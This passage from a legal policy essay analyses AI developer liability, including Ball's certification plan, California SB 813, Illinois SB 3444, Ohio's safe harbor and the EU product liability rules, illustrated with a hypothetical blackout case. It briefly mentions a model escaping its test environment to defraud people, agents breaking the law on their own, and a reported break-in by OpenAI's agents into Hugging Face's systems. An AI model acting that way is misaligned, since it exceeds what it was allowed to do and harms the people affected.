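Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence law would give AI developers too little protection. American law rarely holds the provider of a basic technology liable for what its customers do with it. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the electricity. Ball expects AI to become just as basic. But negligence liability depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee, and a company that sells general intelligence could foresee almost anything people do with it.

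Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue the richest defendant, even if someone else is more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by a business that deployed Manus would find Anthropic by far the easiest company to sue.

He also objects to having courts set safety standards. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and the chance facts of whichever case came first would shape the rules. A single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Tort suits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half of the money reaches the victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or to get it at all.

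The comparison with the phone company is the weakest part of this argument. A phone company does not help callers plan a fraud, whereas an AI developer decides what its model will help with, trains it to refuse certain requests, and can often monitor how people use it. Negligence law also limits a developer's liability for foreseeable misuse, because the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer carelessly left out and show that it would have prevented the harm. Ball's point about uncertainty is stronger, because even a careful developer that would win in the end has to bear the cost and risk of the suit.

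Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could voluntarily join one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year and certify it if it met the standards. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body could withdraw this protection if the developer stopped complying.

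Claims that do not involve misuse by others would go ahead as before. For example, if a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Ball would also leave civil rights, consumer protection and other statutory claims unchanged.

The plan does not require a safety case, though a private body could ask for one. The body's own staff would review any documents it requested before any harm occurred, and a jury would usually never see them. This is an advantage if the staff are better than jurors at judging such documents. But Ball acknowledges that many people with the right expertise would come from the AI industry and might have a financial stake in the companies they were judging. He suggests making them sell such holdings, or capping the share of staff with industry experience.

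If a private body had certified the company in the Larkfield example, hospitals in the blacked-out region would have to prove gross negligence, a much more serious departure from reasonable care. It would not be enough to prove that a careful company would have finished its outside testing or installed a cheap filter.

Ball offers softer versions of the plan. In one, full protection would apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. In another, the presumption would replace full protection and cover all tort claims. Ball concedes that some companies might then not join.

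They would have good reason to hesitate. A plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so presuming that it did changes little unless the statute also demands stronger proof to overcome the presumption. The judge might tell the jury about the presumption, and jurors might be impressed, but the hospitals could still try to win with evidence about the testers' schedule and the missing filter.

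### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

In 2025, California considered a version of this plan in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose product was certified at the time of an injury would have an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage.

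The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defense with only one exception, for intentional misconduct. It was more protective than Ball's own proposal, which does not protect reckless or grossly negligent developers and covers only misuse by others. Under the bill, a certified developer could have used the defense even if its model had malfunctioned while a customer was using it properly.

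The committee's staff also doubted that the certifying bodies would be independent enough. The bill required the Attorney General to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but set no threshold for it, and each body would audit its own independence every year. The Attorney General could not modify a body's plan for certifying developers. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, and that Fathom was one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

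The defense became a presumption within weeks. Under the May 1 version described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The bill then stalled for the year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom planned to try again in 2026 with a different type of legal protection.

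The new version created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes two sets of standards the commission would write. Minimum standards would be used to check whether an AI system complies with state law, and advanced standards to check whether it goes well beyond that. Auditors with proven expertise could become "independent verification organizations" and assess systems against the advanced standards. The committee's long list of provisions includes no liability protection for developers whose systems pass.

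The bill had much more support in this form. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate on August 30, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as law from September 9.

Other states have also been more willing to support verification than to promise legal protection in return. Virginia ordered a study of verification bodies in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, which Fathom also welcomed. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license such bodies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would too, and as drafted it still offers developers protection. Citizen Portal, which covers legislative hearings, reports that a witness pointed to a provision giving verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court.

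The same witness expected schools and health care purchasers to be early users of verification, because they may prefer products with a mark of approval. If so, developers might join for commercial reasons, and legislatures would not need to limit anyone's right to sue. This seriously weakens the argument that protection is necessary as a reward. It weakens Ball's other arguments less, since a mark of approval does not protect a developer from an unpredictable jury.

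### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would give developers stronger protection than any version of SB 813 after the first, and require less of them in return.

The bill applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or on computing power that cost more than $100 million. It shields them from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is one that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, without meaningful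 human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

These definitions produce odd results. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon, the victims could sue the developer for negligence if the weapon seriously injured 90 people, but not if it injured 110. The bill would not protect Larkfield, because its blackout caused only $900 million in damage and criminals were directing the model. If the model had attacked the power stations on its own and done $1.1 billion in damage, Larkfield could have claimed the shield. SB 1047 also singled out very large harms, but it did so to give developers a duty to prevent them, while SB 3444 removes liability for them.

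The shield does not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A reckless developer knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one may have missed something that a careful company would have noticed. The bill would therefore end negligence and strict liability claims over the harms it covers. It does not specify which side must prove whether the developer was reckless.

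To qualify, the developer must publish a safety framework, called a safety and security protocol, and follow it until the model's release. The protocol must give a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, safeguards, cybersecurity, and plans for monitoring the model and responding to problems. It must also explain how the developer decides that a new model needs further assessment.

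Most of this only requires the developer to describe its practices. The developer must explain "whether and how" it uses outside experts, so it could truthfully write that it uses none. It must list actions that it "may take" when a model reaches a threshold, without promising to take any of them. Because the developer has to follow the protocol only before release, it could apparently describe a good monitoring system, neglect it afterward and keep its legal protection.

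When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that identifies the model, summarizes the results of the developer's assessments and lists the steps the developer took to reduce any risks it found. Unlike a safety case, the report does not have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This makes sense for minor updates. The developer could not move far from its last evaluation through a long series of small, untested updates, because the comparison has to be with a model it actually evaluated. But the developer would first decide what counts as a material difference, and a court would review that decision only after a disaster.

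The developer may redact both documents as necessary to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not let the Attorney General see the full protocol, so until there is a lawsuit, perhaps nobody outside the company could tell whether a redaction was justified.

A developer with a similar protocol would automatically be deemed compliant if it also agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or if it made an agreement with a federal agency. That agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models, help the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about models already on the market.

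The European route comes closest to bringing in a safety case, because the EU's code of practice calls for companies to justify why they consider a model's risks acceptable. However, SB 3444 only requires a developer to agree to be bound by the European rules, and the shield does not depend on whether the developer then obeys them. Similarly, the federal agency would not have to conclude that a model was safe, and the agreement would still count if the agency found serious problems. A developer that took the federal route would have to certify to the Illinois Attorney General that its agreement met the requirements. A false statement would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty.

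The wording also leaves unclear whether the exception for intent and recklessness still applies to a developer that takes either route. Such a developer is deemed to have complied with the whole subsection that creates the shield, and that subsection includes the exception. Plaintiffs would argue that the exception still applies because recklessness is not a matter of compliance, but a developer could argue that it does not.

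A developer would also comply with the act if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework. If a court considered California's SB 53 similar enough, large developers would get the Illinois shield for doing what California already required. The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

SB 3444 would not require anyone to decide whether the developer's documents were good. Under SB 1047, Larkfield's unexplained 20 percent limit and its limited attention to hacking tools would both have counted against the company. Under SB 3444, neither would have removed its liability shield. Its broken promise about outside testing might have, but Larkfield could have avoided that risk by promising less.

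### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics of SB 3444

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for it in Illinois. She warned against inconsistent state rules and argued that state laws can work if they lead toward a common federal system. Another OpenAI representative said the company supported approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

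These arguments support uniform rules, but they do not justify immunity for a company that follows the rules and still negligently contributes to a catastrophe. The provisions on Europe, federal agencies and other states would all have reduced the patchwork of rules without the liability shield.

Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill's scope, because the bill covers only critical harms and keeps liability for recklessness, but the description is fair within that scope. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, create an incident reporting system, and make developers liable if their models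 caused certain harms to children. Its position was consistent with its 2024 letters on SB 1047.

Two law professors criticized the bill's central exchange. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that people harmed by highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, said that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

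According to PPC Land, the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, expected its liability shield to shrink, writing in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would continue to hold corporations responsible for negligence. An advocacy group, the Secure AI project, said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. People might respond differently if asked about a shield that companies had to earn.

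Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists SB 315 as the frontier AI law Illinois enacted that session. SB 3444 is not among the enacted laws.

### Proposals for a federal shield

A federal safe harbor would provide more legal certainty than a state one. A developer protected in Illinois could still face suits under the law of other states, and plaintiffs' lawyers would have good reason to file there. For this reason, Ball would prefer that Congress enact his plan, though he designed it so that states could act first.

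The Trump administration has concentrated on stopping states from making their own AI rules. PPC Land reports that the White House urged Congress in a March 2026 policy framework to override state AI laws, on the grounds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The recommendation has no legal force, and overriding state regulation is not the same as shielding developers from lawsuits.

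The two can overlap, however, depending on how Congress words the law. The federal medical device statute bars states from adding "requirements", and in 2008 the Supreme Court read that word to cover many tort claims. Those devices had at least passed a federal review. If Congress used similar language for AI without creating a federal review, developers could get broad protection without having to produce any safety document. Supporters of conditional safe harbors should oppose that outcome almost as strongly as their critics do, because a developer that already has protection has no reason to meet a safe harbor's conditions.

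In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works, how well it performs and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for using the product carefully. This is easier to defend than protecting developers from liability for catastrophic misuse, because a doctor who knows a product's limits can often catch its mistakes, while victims of a chemical attack cannot protect themselves that way.

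Another federal bill could set up the certification system that a liability shield would rely on. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, describes it as an attempt to build a competitive market of independent verifiers for frontier models.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

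Ohio has had a safe harbor for data breaches based on safety documents since November 2018. When customers sue a business in tort, claiming that inadequate security let hackers steal their personal information, the business has an affirmative defense if it had a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The statute lists several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, though Connecticut's only protects businesses from punitive damages.

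Some of the criticisms of SB 3444 do not apply to Ohio's law. A business must follow a framework that someone else wrote, so it cannot earn the defense by setting itself easy rules. It must prove that its program conformed to the framework, and the court can examine whether it did, so a business with good documents but poor security can lose the defense. The program must also suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better security, a test similar to the Hand formula.

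| Proposal or law | What earns the protection | Who judges its quality | What the developer or business gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | An approved safety case, or a credible estimate of computing power | A government agency or accredited auditor | Ordinary negligence rules in place of strict liability |
| Ball | Certification | A licensed private body | No tort liability for misuse by others, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
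| SB 813, March 2025 | Certification | A private body chosen by the Attorney General | An affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Certification | A private body chosen by the Attorney General | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 3444 | A published protocol and transparency report, or a deemed compliance route | Nobody | Immunity for critical harms, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |
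| Ohio's 2018 law | A written cybersecurity program that follows a recognized framework | The court | An affirmative defense to tort claims over data breaches |

It is hard to know how much the Ohio law has improved security. Insurers and large customers also press businesses to adopt the same frameworks, so a business may adopt one for reasons other than the legal defense. Lawsuits also provide little evidence, because data breach cases usually settle or fail on other grounds before a court considers whether the security was reasonable.

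Ohio's law is also a limited guide to frontier AI. Security specialists had years of experience with common kinds of attack before Ohio tied a legal defense to their frameworks. Developers have much less experience of preventing an AI model from helping to cause a catastrophe, and they have no comparable framework for deciding how much testing is enough. A legislature that copied Ohio's law for frontier AI would have to choose a framework before anyone knew whether following it prevented such a catastrophe.

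### Whether protection would freeze safety practice

Supporters of safe harbors have to answer van der Merwe and colleagues' worry that a fully protected developer has little reason to exceed the standard. Discussing SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned more broadly that immunity discourages careful planning and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause.

How serious this problem is depends on where the standard is set. A developer with poor practices might improve them to qualify for protection, while one already above the standard would lose a reason to keep improving. The largest developers already publish the documents SB 3444 requires for protection, so the bill would produce little improvement to offset the lost incentive. Ball wants private bodies to set a standard above ordinary care, which could substantially improve practices at weaker companies.

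Ball answers the freezing objection by arguing that the standard can change. Private bodies would compete with one another, try new methods of testing and monitoring, and use AI to do some of the work. Legislation can also help keep a standard current. Ohio's law gives businesses a year to adapt when a framework is revised, and the first version of SB 813 let the Attorney General revoke a body's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

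These mechanisms would help, but they might be too slow for frontier AI. A body that in 2024 accepted arguments that a model was unable to help with biological weapons would have had to replace them with a standard for safeguards by June 2026, when OpenAI reported a model that could give novices meaningful help. Otherwise, a developer certified under the old standard could have released such a model with full protection.

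Competition could also lower standards if developers all chose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent body's license, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection. If one company's model caused a disaster after lax oversight, competitors with the same certifier would also be exposed to liability, so they would all have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

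That threat might not be credible. A commission would hesitate to expose several major companies to lawsuits because one of them had failed, especially if few other certifiers could take them on. Cancellation might also come too late for the people already hurt. Under the first version of SB 813, legal protection depended on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury, so victims of the disaster that led to a cancellation could still have lost their case.

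Developers would have other reasons to exceed the standard. Ball thinks a good reputation may matter more to them than a government fine, because they want to sell to businesses in regulated industries. The exception for gross negligence would also deter the worst conduct. But neither incentive would do much to encourage a precaution that customers never notice and that only an unusually careful company would take, such as another month of testing for a rare kind of misuse. Ordinary negligence law at least allows a plaintiff to raise such a precaution, though a jury may never hear about it.

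A rebuttable presumption gives developers more reason than immunity does to keep up with the best practice in the industry. If a competitor had adopted a safeguard that the certifier did not yet require, a plaintiff could argue that the certified developer was careless not to adopt it too. But the developer would also lose most of the certainty that a safe harbor is supposed to provide.

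## The view that safety records should help injured people prove their claims

A presumption can also favor the injured person. European product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 require courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. The reasoning is that people harmed by a model usually don't know how its developer built and tested it. On this view, duties to keep and disclose safety records exist mainly to give injured people that information.

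The gap is especially wide for frontier AI. Kierans and colleagues point out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI agent's independence can hide the human choices behind its actions. If a user gives an agent a vague, lawful task and it breaks the law while carrying it out, the user and the developer can each say they neither intended nor foresaw this. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the system's safeguards as a proxy for the care its makers took. A safety case would describe those safeguards for the court.

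A safety case with an obvious flaw may help an injured person prove a claim more than a sound one would. The type of document matters less on this view than in the proposals for safe harbors. Neither of the two European laws discussed below mentions safety cases, but both would let courts order a developer to disclose one if it was relevant.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It covered claims based on fault, the European counterpart of negligence claims. It would have made fault easier to prove without changing what counted as fault.

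Suppose a screening program gives a job applicant a low score, and she suspects that it discriminates against women. Under the proposal, she would first have asked the developer for its records. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing. She would have had to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the developer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the developer proved otherwise.

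A separate presumption concerned causation. The applicant would have had to prove that the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the low score had cost her the job. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the score, the court would have presumed that it had, so she would not have had to trace the error through the program.

The disclosure rule had a large gap for frontier AI because it covered only "high-risk" systems, which the EU's AI Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so someone harmed by one might have had no right under the proposal to see the developer's records.

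The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in an October 2026 debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But rules on how to build AI do not by themselves help an injured person prove a claim.

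### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission proposed a second law on the same day in 2022, and this one passed. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

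The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, specify that this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and they treat an AI provider as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

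The directive does not count information as a product, however, and its recitals give the contents of an e-book as an example. This could matter a great deal for chatbots. If a model gives someone a dangerous recipe, the developer might argue that information caused the harm. The injured person would reply that the defect was in the software, which should have refused the request, and the directive does not settle who is right.

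Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The job applicant could not use it because it does not cover discrimination. As a company, Hugging Face could not use it either, though OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026, as Stanciuc mentions.

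National law may not cap or exclude a manufacturer's liability under the directive, so an EU country could not give developers a shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444 against claims the directive covers.

### Disclosure and the presumptions

A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the recitals, this can mean creating a new document by compiling or sorting existing evidence. A developer ordered to provide a readable account of its test logs could not comply by handing over millions of them unsorted.

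The claimant normally has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the directive allows several shortcuts.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
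| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. The last is the most important for frontier AI. The recitals name machine learning as a technology that can make proof too difficult. A claimant does not have to explain an AI system's inner workings, or how its complexity makes causation hard to show.

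These rules help only if the records exist. The directive penalizes a developer for withholding evidence, but any general duty to write a safety case or run a particular test has to come from other laws. Breaching some record-keeping duties in those laws can affect a claim under the directive, because its recitals apply the presumption for breaking safety rules to a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation. Without such duties, a developer could benefit under a disclosure rule from keeping few records.

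### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defense, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

The European Parliament and Council explain that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that it had missed a relevant academic paper. Knowledge that emerges after the product's release can also count, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with new research on the model's dangers.

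Unexpected behavior does not by itself establish the defense either, because the recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop such behavior remains liable for the harm it causes. It is unclear how courts will reconcile this with the defense when everyone knew that a new model might have hidden abilities but nobody could have found the one that caused the harm.

### How a safety case could help each side

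Suppose the Larkfield blackout happened in Germany under the new rules, and a woman suffered brain damage when her home ventilator lost power. She could claim under the directive, but the hospitals and factories could not. Suppose also that Larkfield had written a safety case arguing that its model could not mount a serious attack on a power station, because the model had succeeded in only 17 percent of simulated break-ins.

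She starts with police evidence that the criminals used Larkfield's model. If the court finds her claim plausible, it can order Larkfield to produce the safety case and the records behind it. The safety case connects each safety claim to its evidence, which helps her lawyers see what else to request. It also helps Larkfield by giving it an organized explanation to present to the court. If Larkfield withholds the records, the court will presume that the model was defective.

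The court must then decide whether the model was as safe as the public has a right to expect. The safety case covered only the model, but the court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, such as hacking tools. Larkfield can use its tests to show what the safeguards did and how the model normally behaved. It gains little by showing that its staff reasoned carefully, because the court is judging the product. A list of known dangers would not protect it from liability either, because under the recitals, warnings cannot make a defective product safe.

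If she still cannot prove a defect or causation, she can argue that the technical difficulty of doing so is excessive. A clear safety case might weaken this argument, because Larkfield could say that it had given her everything she needed, while a long and obscure one would support it. Either way, she would have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

Larkfield could not reduce its liability by blaming the criminals. If a defective product and a third party's act both cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person. Under American negligence law, by contrast, unforeseeable misuse can defeat the claim. But the injured person would still have to prove that Larkfield's model was defective, and a court might decide that criminal misuse alone does not make a model defective.

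Finally, Larkfield might argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. The engineer's memo about hacking tools would probably defeat that defense. If there were no memo and no accessible research had revealed the danger, the safety case could be Larkfield's best evidence, especially if it included a search of the scientific literature and a report from outside testers.

### The start date and national laws

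The original text applied to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered only those that reached it before that date. Neither would have covered products launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December", so the new rules start on 9 December.

A model already on the market stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified, and an update can count as a substantial modification. If product safety law sets no threshold for what is substantial, one factor is whether the manufacturer's initial risk assessment foresaw the change. A safety case with a broad scope, such as the sketch that allows for a year of improvements, could help a developer argue that an update was not a substantial modification. But it would also show that the developer had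 expected the model to become more capable.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress.

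Germany had been behind, but its parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a small-business blog.

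If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, a person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a new disclosure rule into an old statute.

National laws will also differ in some respects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defense altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording in the test for when proof is too difficult. That may conflict with the directive, which does not expressly let countries vary this test.

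### Defective design and inadequate warning in the United States

American plaintiffs already have strong rights to documents. In discovery, each side can demand relevant, unprivileged material if the request is proportionate to the case. Someone who sues an AI developer can therefore ask for its safety case without any new law, if the complaint is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. But the plaintiff has nothing like the European presumptions. In federal court, a jury can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side.

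States use two main tests for defective design. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test works well for a familiar product that fails in an obvious way, but ordinary users may have no clear expectations about how a frontier model behaves when connected to hacking tools.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Many states follow the 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, which requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California lets plaintiffs use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test. Under its risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

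Internal risk analyses can be powerful evidence of an alternative design. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a boy who was severely burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed that the fuel tank was vulnerable. Improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in a much faster collision, and an internal report had recommended delaying a fix to save $20.9 million. These records helped prove that Ford knew of the danger and that a safer design was practical, and they supported $3.5 million in punitive damages.

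A safety case could contain the same kind of evidence. If Larkfield's safety case recorded that a filter would block most instructions for attacking power stations, but that management had rejected it because it slowed the model down, a plaintiff would have evidence of both the alternative design and Larkfield's reason for leaving it out. Records from before the accident are especially useful because American courts usually do not let a plaintiff prove a defect by pointing to a fix made afterward. The same records could also help Larkfield by showing that it tested the filter and found that it blocked thousands of legitimate safety engineers.

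A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. The plaintiff generally has to show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a risk, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it. An internal analysis can prove what the company knew, and the published instructions show what it told users. If a safety case described a serious failure that the user guide omitted, the difference would be strong evidence for an injured user. It would help victims of the blackout less, because they never read the guide, and criminals would have ignored a warning.

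### Whether American law treats AI as a product

These tests apply only if AI is a product. The *Restatement* definition, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, begins with "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also allows courts to include other things that are distributed and used in a similar way, so software could qualify.

Courts are more reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on a reference book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, though it suggested software that fails to do its job might be a product.

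The judge in the *Garcia* chatbot case made a similar distinction in May 2025. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review that ruling, though plaintiffs in other chatbot lawsuits have also made product claims. The distinction is harder to apply to a frontier model than to an app's age check, because the model is designed to produce words, so a harmful answer can be both a design failure, such as a missing safeguard, and an expression of ideas.

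Congress could settle the question nationally. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Unless Congress passes such a law, each state's courts and legislature will decide the question.

### Trade secrets and the cost of disclosure

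Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over safety records. A detailed safety case might reveal how a company trains its models, which tests it runs and where its safeguards are weakest, and competitors or criminals could use that information.

The directive's protections mainly cover commercial secrets. Courts must weigh both sides' interests before ordering disclosure, and they can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing, or allow access only to a redacted version. American judges have similar powers, and in software cases they sometimes let experts inspect code only on a secured computer. The same methods could protect dangerous technical details. But heavy redaction would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because a claimant's expert cannot find the flaw in a test without knowing how the developer ran it. Giving a few approved experts the full record is usually the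 better compromise.

Companies also worry about facing more lawsuits and about the cost of collecting and explaining records. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to clarify when courts should presume a defect or a causal link. Participants at a meeting in March 2026 warned that different national rules would increase the risk of litigation. Reed Smith adds that many EU countries do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so disclosure could reach internal legal advice.

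The requirement of a plausible claim should stop some speculative lawsuits, and under the recitals courts should not allow unfocused searches. Good records can also save a developer money. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have not stifled innovation. But both industries had settled engineering methods to document, while a frontier developer may have to rewrite its records each time its tests change.

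Employees may write less candidly if they expect an opposing lawyer to read their work, and these safeguards do less to address that problem. Compiling evidence would also be harder for some developers than for others. A large developer that already writes a safety case for each release could answer a court order mostly from its files, while a small company might have to reconstruct months of testing during a lawsuit.

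## The view that developers should pay for harm whatever their documents say

Even under the new European directive, an injured person normally has to prove that the model was defective. Supporters of strict liability would remove that requirement, at least for the most dangerous models. If a model caused the harm, its developer would pay, and a good safety case would be no defense. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who thought SB 1047 demanded too little, has argued for this view since early 2024.

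### Why Weil distrusts the reasonable care test

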